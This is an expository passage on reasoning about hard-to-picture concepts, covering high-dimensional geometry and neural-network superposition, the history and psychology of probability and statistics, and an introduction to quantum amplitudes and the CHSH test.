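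Mathematicians clearly understand hyperbolic geometry. They can explain why a triangle's area has a limit, predict how a circle grows as its radius increases, and apply the theory to problems that Lobachevsky never considered. There is much less evidence that they have an intuition for it, and none of these experiments tested people who had worked with the geometry for years. A specialist may see at a glance that two arcs in the disk, which represent hyperbolic lines, never meet. But she is looking at a flat drawing, and she might still turn the wrong way if she had to walk back to her starting point in hyperbolic space.

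## Spaces of more than three dimensions: reasoning without a picture

Specialists in hyperbolic geometry can look at the Poincaré disk, but nobody has a comparable drawing of a space with a hundred dimensions. Statisticians and engineers still calculate in such spaces every day, mostly by extending formulas they first learned in plane geometry.

### Distance and angle by formula

A *dimension* is an independent coordinate, a number that can change while the others stay the same. A place on a map has two coordinates and a drone in the air has three. A doctor who records a patient's temperature, pulse, weight and age has four numbers, so she can treat the patient as a point in a four-dimensional space. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has one brightness value per pixel, so it is a point in a 10,000-dimensional space.

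Distance carries over through Pythagoras' theorem. If two points differ by a₁ in the first coordinate, a₂ in the second and so on, then

distance = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

In a four-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, opposite corners are exactly 2 apart, and in a hundred-dimensional one they are 10 apart.

Angles work the same way. For two arrows a and b that start at the same point,

cosine of the angle = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

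The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, the arrows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1) both have length 2, and the sum on top is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. The cosine is therefore 2/(2 × 2) = 1/2, so the angle is 60°. A student can work this out with no idea of what the arrows look like, but this shows only working use.

### A ball in a box

Most people picture a ball that touches every wall of its box as filling most of the box. That is roughly right in two and three dimensions, and badly wrong in ten:

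| Dimensions | Share of the cube that the ball fills |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% |
| 3 | 52.4% |
| 4 | 30.8% |
| 6 | 8.1% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

The first figure is the area of a circle of radius 1, which is π, divided by the area of a square with sides of 2, which is 4. Going from n − 2 dimensions to n multiplies the share by π/(2n). In ten dimensions, the share is therefore π/4 × π/8 × π/12 × π/16 × π/20, or about 0.0025.

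An argument about averages also explains this without a picture. A random point in the box has coordinates between −1 and 1, and the square of each coordinate is 1/3 on average. The point lies inside the ball only if the squares of its coordinates add up to 1 or less. In two dimensions they add up to 2/3 on average, so most points are inside. In ten dimensions the average is 10/3, and a point is inside only if nearly all its coordinates are small. Someone who follows this argument can predict that the ball will fill almost none of the box in fifty dimensions, so she understands the result, though she may have no intuition for it.

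Two random arrows in a space of many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, whereas in three dimensions they can easily point in similar directions. If both arrows have length 1, we can choose coordinates so that the first is (1, 0, 0, …, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of the second arrow. The squares of that arrow's n coordinates add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/n. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√n in size. In 100 dimensions that is 0.1, an angle of about 84° or 96°. In 10,000 dimensions it is 0.01, and the arrows are typically within about half a degree of perpendicular.

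### How mathematicians say they do it

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton once jokingly advised students who had to think about fourteen dimensions to picture three and say "fourteen" to themselves very loudly. People commonly reason about higher dimensions by picturing three, but in the example of the ball in the box, that picture gives the wrong answer.

Analogy is safer when it follows a rule from one dimension to the next. *A Visualization Method of Four Dimensional Polytopes by Oval Display* (2016) takes Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland* as its model. In the novel, a square living in a plane meets a sphere and sees only its cross-section, a circle. As the sphere passes through the plane, the circle grows from a point and shrinks again. By the same rule, a four-dimensional ball passing through a room would look like an ordinary ball that appears, grows, shrinks and vanishes.

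Slices can reveal less obvious facts. If a cube passes through a plane corner first, its slice begins as a triangle, becomes a regular hexagon halfway through and ends as a triangle. If a four-dimensional cube, or *hypercube*, passes through ordinary space corner first, its slice begins as a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces) and becomes a regular octahedron halfway through.

Alicia Boole Stott, who had no university education, worked out slices of the regular four-dimensional solids in the late 19th century and built them in cardboard. The Dutch geometer Pieter Schoute had calculated the middle slices, and her models agreed with his results. The two then worked together for years. Her success is good evidence that a person can have reliable spatial judgement in four dimensions, because Schoute's calculations were an independent check on her models.

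A projection, the other common aid, is the shadow of an object in a space with fewer dimensions. A hypercube's shadow can look like a small cube inside a larger one, with their corners joined. In the hypercube the two cubes are the same size, and the inner one looks smaller only because it is further away in the fourth dimension. According to *Higher Dimensional Graphics* (2021), every way of displaying four-dimensional objects has to remove dimensions, so viewers have to reconstruct what is missing.

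Some mathematicians do without such images. Terence Tao suggested on the website MathOverflow thinking of a high-dimensional space as all the states of a system with many adjustable parts, such as all possible images of a million pixels. The argument about random points in a box similarly replaces a shape with a question about chance. William Thurston, a geometer famous for his spatial imagination, wrote in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that people think well spatially but are poor at turning what they grasp back into a picture. He thought mathematicians therefore had more and better figures in their heads than in their papers. If so, a learner can't pick up Thurston's way of seeing from his diagrams alone.

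### Finding the way in a four-dimensional maze

Such reports are hard to check. For *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008), Aflalo and Graziano wanted a test that nobody could pass just by feeling at home in four dimensions. Five adults practised on their own computers, typically for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. They steered through virtual corridors with three right-angled bends. In the four-dimensional mazes, one bend went left or right, one went up or down, and one went "hot" or "cold", the two directions of the fourth dimension. Red and blue tints helped players tell hot from cold. At the end of the corridor, the player had to point straight back to the hidden entrance, and the program then showed the error in degrees.

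Random pointing gives an average error of 90°. A simulated player with perfect judgement in three dimensions, who ignored the fourth, was off by 28°, so only a smaller error would be evidence that a person was judging the fourth dimension as well. Four of the five people had average errors between 7.6° and 16.8° in their last ten runs, having spent between 98 and 323 minutes in the four-dimensional mazes. By then, two of them were slightly more accurate in four dimensions than in three. The fifth person still had an average error of 28.1° after 215 minutes and about 160 runs.

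Most of the players improved in two steps. One player's error began at 97°, dropped to around 46° within about 20 runs and stayed there for more than a hundred runs. Then it fell again, to 15.7°. Aflalo and Graziano suggest that players first used their three-dimensional skills and later gained insight into the fourth dimension.

Success was rarer in an earlier experiment at the University of California, Irvine, described in the Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab's *4D*. Players walked through a home room and three others, then judged the direction and distance of the home room. All of them improved, but only two took every kind of four-dimensional rotation into account.

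The players in Aflalo and Graziano's mazes learned something that people on Kim and Doeller's curved virtual planet did not. But the players also saw their error after every run, while the people on the planet never saw the correct way home.

### Seeing or bookkeeping

Aflalo and Graziano argue that no simple trick could solve their mazes. Players could move only forwards or backwards, so they had to rotate at each bend, and a corridor that had been ahead might end up to their left or, in the fourth dimension, on their cold side. This kept them from treating the fourth dimension as a separate reading, like the temperature on a thermometer.

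The psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang objected that players could still find the direction of the entrance by algebra, according to *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020). Suppose a player goes forward 5 cubes, so the entrance is 5 behind. She turns left, and "5 behind" becomes "5 to the left". She goes forward 4 and turns to the hot side, and "4 behind" becomes "4 to the hot side". She goes forward 6 and turns upwards, and "6 behind" becomes "6 above". She goes forward 3 and stops. The entrance is now 5 to the left, 4 to the hot side, 6 above and 3 behind. She still has to turn these four numbers into a direction, which takes practice, but she never has to picture anything. A player who suddenly improved after a hundred runs might have seen the geometry, or might have discovered this method. Aflalo and Graziano did not know which strategies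 their players used.

Later experimenters tried tasks that were harder to solve by calculation. In 2009 Ambinder, Wang and others showed four adults a series of slices through four-dimensional tetrahedra, as if the viewer were walking along the fourth dimension. The viewers judged the distance between two corners or the orientation of a surface. Ogmen and colleagues report that the true values accounted for between 29% and 81% of the variation in the answers, depending on the person and the task, which is well above chance. The viewers received no feedback, so they could hardly have learned a trick by trial and error.

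But even in four-dimensional space, a length has only one dimension and an angle lies in a plane. Wang therefore asked three adults to judge the *hypervolume*, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume, of rotating objects. Their estimates again rose with the true values. Other researchers disputed whether the task required a four-dimensional mental image, and viewers could probably make rough estimates by noticing that bigger objects cast bigger shadows.

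In an experiment described in the same review, Miwa, Sakai and Hashimoto (2018) gave 12 people up to three hours to explore a hypercube by changing their point of view. Eight then reached at least 70% of the checkpoints on a route through four-dimensional space. Seven of the 12 correctly answered at least 70% of the questions about which coloured side was opposite another. Most people answer such questions about an ordinary cube by turning it in their heads.

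*Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether students could recognize rigid objects in three and four dimensions by sight. The students watched two objects rotate in a virtual-reality headset and had three seconds to say which one kept its shape. A rotating hypercube is rigid, but its three-dimensional shadow stretches and folds, so the students had to ignore the changes that came from rotation alone. When they could move their heads, they were right about 97% of the time for cubes and 91% for hypercubes.

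He and colleagues call this "3 1/2 D perception", because the students used four-dimensional information but did not appear to experience a fourth dimension. Even this name may overstate the result, since the students may only have noticed the extra shearing that the program added to the non-rigid objects. The analysis also covered only five people, one of the six original participants was an author, and practice made no clear difference to accuracy.

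People can also act well in a strange space without seeing it differently. Ogmen and colleagues mention people who wore glasses that turned the world upside down. They learned to ride a bicycle through city streets, but the world generally did not come to look upright. Similarly, a good score in a maze could reflect a real skill in four dimensions without involving a four-dimensional picture.

Formal knowledge seems to help people gain such skills. Collins, Regenbrecht and Langlotz (2021), in *Expertise and Experience in VR-supported learning*, let people turn hypercubes by hand in virtual reality. In their main study of 70 people, both mathematically trained people and laypeople gained some non-verbal grasp of hypercubes, but the trained people gained more. They may have had better spatial skills to begin with. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that theory gets in the way of intuition.

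### Directions inside a neural network

High-dimensional geometry matters for learning concepts from AI models. A layer of a neural network, one stage of its calculation, turns each word or image into a list of numbers, often several thousand. The list is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers often model a machine concept as a direction in this space, and have looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero this way. To measure how strongly the concept is present, they multiply each number in the list by the matching coordinate of the direction and add up the results, as in the formula for angles.

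A space of 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 directions that are all exactly perpendicular to one another. But if they need only be within 6° of perpendicular, a standard probability argument shows there is room for more than 70 billion. A network can therefore hold far more concepts than it has dimensions, an arrangement called *superposition*.

Superposition causes interference between concepts. Suppose 100 concepts are active at once, each with strength 1 and in a random direction. When the network checks for another concept that is absent, each of the 100 shifts the result up or down by about 0.01. These shifts partly cancel, and their typical total is 0.01 × √100, or 0.1, which is easy to distinguish from the 1 that a present concept would produce. If 10,000 concepts were active, the total would be about 1, and an absent concept would look the same as a present one. Superposition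 therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time, as when a recipe activates nothing about tax law.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) shows this in tiny networks. When the features in the data were rare enough, a network with two dimensions stored five of them, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. The square of a typical cosine is 1/n, so doubling the number of dimensions should halve this measure of interference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) reports that the errors of several families of open language models fall with width in roughly this way. This evidence is indirect, since wider models differ in other respects too.

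Some concepts take more than one direction to represent. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line of text. The model tracks the number of characters in the line, and its representations of successive counts lie along a curve that winds through several dimensions. A researcher who looked only for directions would find fragments of this curve, each responding to a range of lengths, and might mistake them for separate concepts.

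People can learn a concept stored as a direction in thousands of dimensions without picturing the space, by finding out which inputs give high values along that direction and what those inputs have in common. But a researcher who relies on three-dimensional intuition can misjudge how concepts are related. Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.1. In three dimensions this would not be evidence of a relationship, because nine out of ten random pairs have a cosine at least that far from zero. In 10,000 dimensions it is ten times the typical value for random directions, so the two concepts are almost certainly related.

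## Probability and statistics: a way of reasoning that needs training

People have far more experience with chance than with hundred-dimensional cubes. They have rolled dice for thousands of years, often for money, so they had good reason to work out their chances. Yet mathematicians developed a general method for doing so only in the 1650s. Although children now learn this method at school, even people with doctorates still make elementary mistakes with it.

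### Gambling without probability

People in the ancient world often left matters to chance on purpose. Zabell, in *Twenty Years After*, lists games, divination and the selection of juries, and notes that they had no calculus of probability. Their equipment may not fully explain this. Many ancient gamblers threw the ankle bones of sheep, which land on some sides more often than others, so counting the sides gives the wrong odds. But in *The Emergence of Probability* (2006, first published in 1975), the philosopher Hacking reports that he spent an afternoon rolling ancient dice in a Cairo museum and found them very well balanced.

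China under the last emperors and the early Republic provides a better-documented case. In the popular "flower lottery", players typically chose one of 36 mythical figures and received 30 times their stake if they were right. Someone who bets a coin on every figure pays 36 coins and gets 30 back, so the house keeps a sixth of the money. *The Cultural Evolution of Games of Chance* (Hong, 2024) collected 94 critical articles that gave the number of figures or the payout. Only seven alluded to the house's advantage, and most of those were vague. One critic believed that the lottery had 34 figures and paid 34 times the stake, which would be a fair bet. He still warned against playing because it is so hard to guess one figure out of 34.

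Hong argues that the managers didn't understand the odds either. They chose the winning figure themselves and tried to outguess the players, although a random choice would have made them money in the long run. Chinese gambling houses in the eastern United States decorated their rooms in white, the colour of mourning, to bring their customers bad luck. Still, nearly all the recorded games favoured the house, most of them by 5% to 30%. Hong suggests that new houses copied the successful ones, so profitable odds spread without anyone calculating them. Hong admits this is speculative, and some managers may have followed a rule of thumb, such as paying a little less than the number of figures. But if Hong is even roughly right, an industry can depend on probability for generations without anyone discovering the concept.

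### Hacking's explanation and its critics

In Hacking's account, Europeans before the 17th century lacked a certain idea of evidence. They called an opinion "probable" if respected authorities approved of it. Physicians and alchemists, who could not prove their claims as geometers could, looked for signs in nature, such as a symptom that points to a disease. Around 1660 the two ideas merged. People began to treat signs as a kind of testimony from nature, which they could trust more or less depending on how often it had been right. This introduced degrees between certain knowledge and opinion, which scholars had previously kept separate.

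Hacking thought this double origin explains why "probability" still means two things, a degree of belief and a frequency. Daston (2007), in *The History of Emergences*, gives the example of a 70% chance of rain, which could mean that the forecasters are 70% sure of rain or that it rained on 70% of similar days in the past. The mathematics is the same for both, so people easily slip from one meaning to the other. Physicists have a related dispute about the probabilities in quantum mechanics.

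Many historians doubt that the change was so sudden. Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell found much the same idea of evidence in ancient works on rhetoric and divination, and Hacking later acknowledged the force of their objection. The historian James Franklin wrote a long book, *The Science of Conjecture*, about how people weighed evidence before 1650. Medieval lawyers, for example, counted a single good witness as half a proof. *De vetula*, a 13th-century Latin poem, gives the 216 ways three dice can fall.

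Hacking claimed only that people lacked the concept of evidence that comes in degrees. His claim allows that they had always drawn conclusions from signs, such as a red sky in the morning. It holds up for sailors, but less well for lawyers who graded the strength of their proofs. The critics' examples suggest that Europeans had most of the parts of probability theory for centuries before anyone combined them.

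Daston admires Hacking's book but points out that he, like other historians of this kind, explains how a startling idea appears but not how it later comes to seem so obvious that people can hardly imagine being without it. She suspects that everyday practices cause this change. Anyone who hopes that people will absorb strange concepts from AI models would want to know which practices those are.

### The problem of points

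In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about the *problem of points*, an old gambling question about how two players should divide the stakes if they have to stop a game early. According to Towards Data Science's *The Empire of Chance*, their correspondence counts as the founding document of mathematical probability, although others had calculated chances before.

In 1494 Luca Pacioli had divided the stakes in proportion to the rounds each player had won. Niccolò Tartaglia objected that, under this rule, a player ahead by one round to none would take everything, even at the start of a long game. He decided that mathematics could not settle the question and that a judge should.

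Suppose each round is a fair coin toss, the stakes are 64 coins, and Anna needs two more wins while Ben needs three. Fermat's method is to count the ways the remaining rounds could go.

1. Four more rounds are certain to decide the game, because Ben cannot win three of them if Anna wins two.
2. Four rounds can go in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely ways.
3. Anna wins all four rounds in one of these ways, exactly three in four ways and exactly two in six ways.
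4. She therefore wins the game in 11 of the 16 ways and Ben in the other five, so she should get 44 coins and he should get 20.

The mathematician Gilles de Roberval objected that the players would not really play four rounds, because they would stop if Anna won the next two. Pascal answered that they could agree to play on for fun without changing who had won. He also had a method that needs no imaginary rounds. It works backwards from the end of the game, and at each score a player's fair share is the average of her share if she wins the next round and her share if she loses it.

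| Wins Anna needs | Wins Ben needs | Anna's fair share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (64 + 0) / 2 = 32 |
| 1 | 2 | (64 + 32) / 2 = 48 |
| 1 | 3 | (64 + 48) / 2 = 56 |
| 2 | 2 | 32, by symmetry |
| 2 | 3 | (56 + 32) / 2 = 44 |

Pacioli could have done all of this arithmetic. He and Tartaglia looked at the rounds already played, whereas Pascal and Fermat looked only at those still to come, including some that would never take place. Even good mathematicians found it hard to accept counting rounds that would never be played. A century later, Jean d'Alembert argued that the chance of at least one head in two tosses is 2/3, because the game can end in three ways: heads at once, tails then heads, or tails twice. The first way is twice as likely as each of the others, so the right answer is 3/4.

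### From dice to measurements and populations

Gamblers can work out their chances by counting the equally likely ways dice can fall, but nobody can list the equally likely ways a person might die. In a book published in 1713, Jakob Bernoulli showed how to estimate chances from experience instead. If three-fifths of the pebbles in an urn are white, the share of white ones in a long series of draws will very probably be close to three-fifths, and this becomes more probable with more draws. This is the *law of large numbers*. Bernoulli calculated that after 25,550 draws, the share would be at least a thousand times as likely to be within two percentage points of the true value as to be further away.

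Astronomers had a similar problem, because repeated measurements of the same star disagree. Today the obvious solution is to take an average. But in the 1740s the great mathematician Leonhard Euler, who had 75 observations of Jupiter and Saturn, was afraid that combining them would make their errors add up. The astronomer Tobias Mayer had 27 observations of a crater on the moon and simply added them together in three groups of nine. Mayer was right, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the errors are independent and don't lean to one side, then

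typical error of the average = typical error of one measurement / √(number of measurements)

so 100 measurements are ten times as accurate as one. Adrien-Marie Legendre published a general method for combining observations in 1805, and Carl Friedrich Gauss soon connected it with the bell-shaped curve of errors.

In the 1830s the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet applied the same thinking to people. Each murder has its own causes, yet the number of murders in France hardly changed from year to year. *Ian Hacking on chance as worldview* (2013) describes Hacking's second book on the subject as a history of how people came to think about populations of events rather than separate individuals.

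Francis Galton then found a pattern in populations that still misleads people. In his data from the 1880s, parents who were three inches taller than average had children who were only about two inches taller than average. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. It happens because extreme height comes partly from luck, which relatives don't share. People can mistake it for the effect of a force that pulls families back towards the middle, but very tall children also had parents who were, on average, shorter than they were, and no force can act backwards in time.

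### What people know without school

Experiments with coloured chips suggest that people have some natural intuitions about chance. Laura Fontanari and colleagues tested Kaqchikel and K'iche' Maya adults who had never been to school and lived in remote Guatemalan villages. According to Medical Xpress' *Humans could have an innate sense of probability, research shows* (2014), these adults did as well as Italian adults and Mayan schoolchildren aged seven to nine.

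*Basic understanding of posterior probability* (Girotto and Pighin, 2015) describes a task of this kind. A box contains five red chips, four of them round and one square, and three green chips, all square. Before the experimenter takes a chip without looking, unschooled adults and five-year-olds predict that it will be red. The experimenter then says that the chip feels square. Three of the four square chips are green, and most people correctly change their prediction to green. They update a probability on new evidence without using numbers or formulas.

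Small changes to the task can remove this ability. If the experimenter draws repeatedly from the same box and asks for a prediction each time, young children tend to name the colour they did not name last time. Their intuition seems to depend on comparing a few possibilities they can see.

In *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, Schulze and Hertwig (2021) try to explain why babies look like good statisticians and adults like bad ones. Experimenters let babies watch balls come out of a box, but give adults a written summary. Schulze and Hertwig think people process experience and symbols differently. However, Girotto and Pighin note that adults also make mistakes when they learn about a disease from a series of individual patient records, so experience does not always help.

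### The same problem in percentages and in counts

The best-known examples of poor statistical reasoning come from written problems about medical tests. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses one about breast cancer. In this problem, 1% of women aged forty who attend routine screening have the disease. The test is positive for 80% of the women who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. How likely is a woman with a positive test to have breast cancer?

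*Bayes' rule*, named after the 18th-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the answer:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The chance is about 8%. In a study by David Eddy that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite, 95 out of 100 physicians estimated it at 70% to 80%. They apparently confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. They also gave too little weight to the *base rate*, the share of women who have the disease.

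The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found this neglect of base rates in many settings. In an experiment published in 1973, they told some people that a man came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. People used these numbers sensibly when they knew nothing else about the man. But when they also read a description that gave no clue to his profession, they put the chance that he was an engineer at about 50%, whichever numbers they had been given. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people judge by resemblance, and that they seemed to ignore the numbers because the description resembled an engineer as much as a lawyer. A year earlier, they had written that when man evaluates evidence, he "is not Bayesian at all". According to Lejarraga (2021), their work profoundly changed how psychologists, and later economists,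 saw people's statistical reasoning.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought this conclusion went too far. Someone who fails at long division in Roman numerals may still be able to divide. They gave people the same medical problem in *natural frequencies*, the counts that a doctor would collect by keeping track of her patients:

- Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer.
- Of these 10, 8 test positive.
- Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive.

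Now the answer is 8 / (8 + 95), again about 8%. In this form, participants without statistical training reasoned correctly in up to half of the cases.

The counts are easier to use because they already include the base rate, so readers don't have to multiply by it. Counts that don't reflect the base rate would not help. If researchers had tested 100 women with cancer and 100 without, about 80 of the first group and 10 of the second would have tested positive. Those figures make it seem that nearly 90% of women who test positive have cancer, because cancer is far more common in such a study than in a screening clinic.

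### How much the counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested students. In another study, which they described in 1999, physicians gave the right answer in 46% of cases when they saw counts. Later research has made the effect look smaller. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, set out to combine twenty years of such studies. Their full analysis, published in 2017, covered 35 articles and 226 performance estimates. On average, about 4% of people solved the problems when they were given in percentages, and about 24% when they were given in natural frequencies.

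So counts make people about six times as likely to succeed, but three-quarters still fail. When Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and Stefan Krauss investigated why, they found that many participants turned the counts back into percentages and then became confused (in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, edited by Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues, 2019). Kaplan and Du found no benefit from changing the format in a statistics class. Girotto and Pighin report that almost all the pregnant women in two studies, many of whom had not gone beyond high school, misjudged realistic prenatal test results even when they saw counts. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because these women had a personal interest in the answer.

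Researchers also disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think evolution prepared the mind to learn from events one at a time, as they occur. Others think counts make it easier to see that the 8 women are part of the 103. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer compared the two explanations in *Ecological rationality or nested sets* and found that people's thinking style and capacity predicted how well they did. This fits the second explanation better, because an evolved, automatic ability should not depend much on careful thought.

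Changing the format doesn't change what a person knows. Someone who correctly divides 8 by 103 today may be as confused as ever tomorrow by a leaflet that gives percentages. She may also be unable to say what would happen if the disease were ten times as common. (The chance would rise to about 48%, since 80 women with cancer and about 86 without it would test positive.) She can use one well-chosen presentation, but whoever chose it did most of the thinking. Software could present an AI model's predictions just as helpfully without teaching its users any of the model's concepts.

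But people can learn to make the translation themselves. In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer reported a computer course of less than two hours that taught people to turn percentages into counts. It worked better than a course on Bayes' rule, and the skill lasted longer. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems. Those who had learned to use counts could now put a problem into a helpful format when nobody had done it for them.

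### What training changes

Kahneman and Tversky told 95 students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies born were boys. More than half said the numbers would be about the same. In fact, the small hospital should have about 55 such days and the large one about 25, because the proportion of boys varies more in small samples.

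In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) tried to teach people the law of large numbers. They believed that people already have a rough intuitive version of it, which teaching can improve. The sessions took less than an hour, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society*. Some participants learned about samples in the abstract, using urns of coloured balls, while others worked through everyday examples. Both kinds of lesson led people to reason statistically more often and better. People who studied examples from one area, such as sport, improved just as much on problems from other areas.

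That is much better transfer than most teaching of mechanics achieves, but some of it fades. In 1991 Fong and Nisbett retested people two weeks after a lesson. The participants did as well as before in the area they had practised. In other areas they had lost part of the gain, but still did better than people without the lesson.

Longer training has larger effects. One test question is about Catherine, who often has an excellent first meal at a restaurant but is usually disappointed when she goes back. An excellent meal is partly luck, so the next one is likely to be less good. People with doctorates in science nearly always gave this kind of statistical answer, though it is natural to blame the chef or Catherine's raised expectations. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, found that graduate study in psychology and medicine greatly improved this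 kind of reasoning. Graduate study in chemistry did not, which suggests that the improvement came from working with uncertain evidence and not just from being clever and getting older.

Even people trained in statistics don't always think statistically. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, found that people are more likely to do so when the role of chance is clear, or when their culture expects it. Most sports fans know that a weak team can win one match, but fewer employers think of a job interview as a small sample of someone's behaviour. People seem to keep judging by resemblance after they learn statistics, just as they keep their intuitive theories of motion after they learn physics.

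### Researchers and p-values

Scientists who use statistics every day misread one of its most common results, the *p-value*. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if some hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, is true. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten tosses. A fair coin gives at least nine heads or at least nine tails in 22 of the 1,024 possible sequences, so the p-value is about 0.02. Researchers commonly call a result "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05.

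If biased coins are rare, the coin is still probably fair. Concluding that it has only a 2% chance of being fair is the same mistake that Eddy's physicians made. Say there are 100,000 coins, of which 100 land heads 90% of the time and the rest are fair. If someone tosses each coin ten times, about 74 of the biased coins and 2,146 of the fair ones will give a result this extreme, so a coin that does so is about 97% likely to be fair.

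In 2002 Heiko Haller and Stefan Krauss showed people in German psychology departments a statistically significant result and six false statements about it. One was that the result gives the probability that there is no effect. Every student accepted at least one statement, as did about 90% of the psychologists who did not teach statistics and 80% of the instructors who did. The sample was only 113 people, and the statements were meant to be tempting. Even so, most of these instructors could calculate a p-value but could not reliably say what it meant.

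People misunderstand p-values partly because of their history. Ronald Fisher, who made p-values popular in the 1920s, used them to measure the evidence against a hypothesis. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule that would limit the rate of errors in the long run. Many textbooks combined the two approaches without mentioning that their inventors disagreed. In 2016 the American Statistical Association felt it necessary to state that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true. Beyth-Marom, Fidler and Cumming argue that statisticians should use research into how people understand statistical methods to decide which methods to choose and how to teach them.

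The misreading affects which findings scientists believe. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of which are true, and their experiments detect a true effect 80% of the time. They will get 80 significant results from the true hypotheses and, at the usual threshold of 0.05, 45 from the 900 false ones. More than a third of their significant findings will be wrong. A researcher who thinks 0.05 is the chance that a significant finding is wrong will expect no more than one in twenty to be.

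## Quantum mechanics: correct use without an agreed meaning

Physicists agree on how to do quantum calculations, and engineers rely on the results to design computer chips and medical scanners. But physicists have argued for a century about what the calculations mean without agreeing, so they can't look up the answer the way a psychologist who misreads a p-value can look up what it means. Quantum mechanics may therefore be a case of people mastering a concept without understanding it.

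### States and amplitudes

In quantum mechanics, a *state* is a list of numbers called *amplitudes*, one for each possible result of a measurement. The probability of a result is the square of its amplitude's size. For example, a polarising filter, like the lenses in some sunglasses, either absorbs a photon, the smallest unit of light, or lets it through. If the photon's polarisation is at an angle θ to the filter's axis, the amplitude is cos θ for passing and sin θ for absorption. At 30° these are about 0.87 and 0.5, so the photon has a 75% chance of passing.

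Amplitudes can also be negative or complex (the size of *a* + *bi* is √(*a*² + *b*²)), so they can cancel. Suppose an arrangement of half-silvered mirrors gives a photon two routes to a detector, with an amplitude of 1/2 for one route and −1/2 for the other. If nothing records the route, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring. The sum is 0, so no photon arrives. If someone blocks one route, only one amplitude is left, and the probability that the photon arrives rises to 1/4. That increase makes no sense if each photon simply takes one route or the other.

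Between measurements, the amplitudes change smoothly and predictably, according to an equation Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. A measurement, however, gives a single result at random. The theory doesn't specify what counts as a measurement or how a measurement produces one result, and physicists call this the *measurement problem*. *What's Wrong with This Pillow?* (Mermin, 1989) gives the example of a neutron in a hollow sphere lined with counters. The neutron's state changes continuously as it decays, but a counter goes off at an unpredictable moment.

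### A test that pre-set answers fail

Many people first assume that the photon had a definite property all along and that physicists just don't know what it is. In the 1960s John Bell found a way to test this idea. The CHSH test, named after the four physicists who published it in 1969, is a practical version.

A source sends out pairs of photons, one to Alice and one to Bob, who are far apart. Alice sets her filter to one of two angles, and Bob sets his to one of two others. They choose at random for every pair. Each writes down +1 if the photon passes and −1 if it doesn't.

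Suppose each pair leaves the source with its answers already fixed, and that Alice's choice of angle can't affect Bob's photon or the other way round. Every pair then carries four numbers, each +1 or −1: A and A′ for Alice's two angles, and B and B′ for Bob's. Now consider the sum

S = AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. Either way, S is 2 or −2. Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products for each pair, but by choosing their measurements at random, they can estimate the average of each product over many pairs. If the answers were fixed in advance, those averages would combine to a value between −2 and 2.

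Physicists can prepare pairs in an *entangled* state, in which the two photons share one list of amplitudes. Each photon passes its own filter half the time. But if Alice's photon passes, Bob's behaves as if its polarisation matched the angle of her filter, and passes his filter with probability cos² θ, where θ is the angle between the filters. If hers doesn't pass, his fails to pass with the same probability. With well-chosen angles, the results are:

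| Alice's filter | Bob's filter | Results agree | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 22.5° | 85.4% | +0.707 |
| 0° | −22.5° | 85.4% | +0.707 |
| 45° | 22.5° | 85.4% | +0.707 |
| 45° | −22.5° | 14.6% | −0.707 |

The average product is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. Adding the first three averages and subtracting the last gives S = 4 × 0.707 = 2√2, or about 2.83. Pre-set answers cannot give a value above 2, but experimenters have repeatedly measured such values in many kinds of tests.

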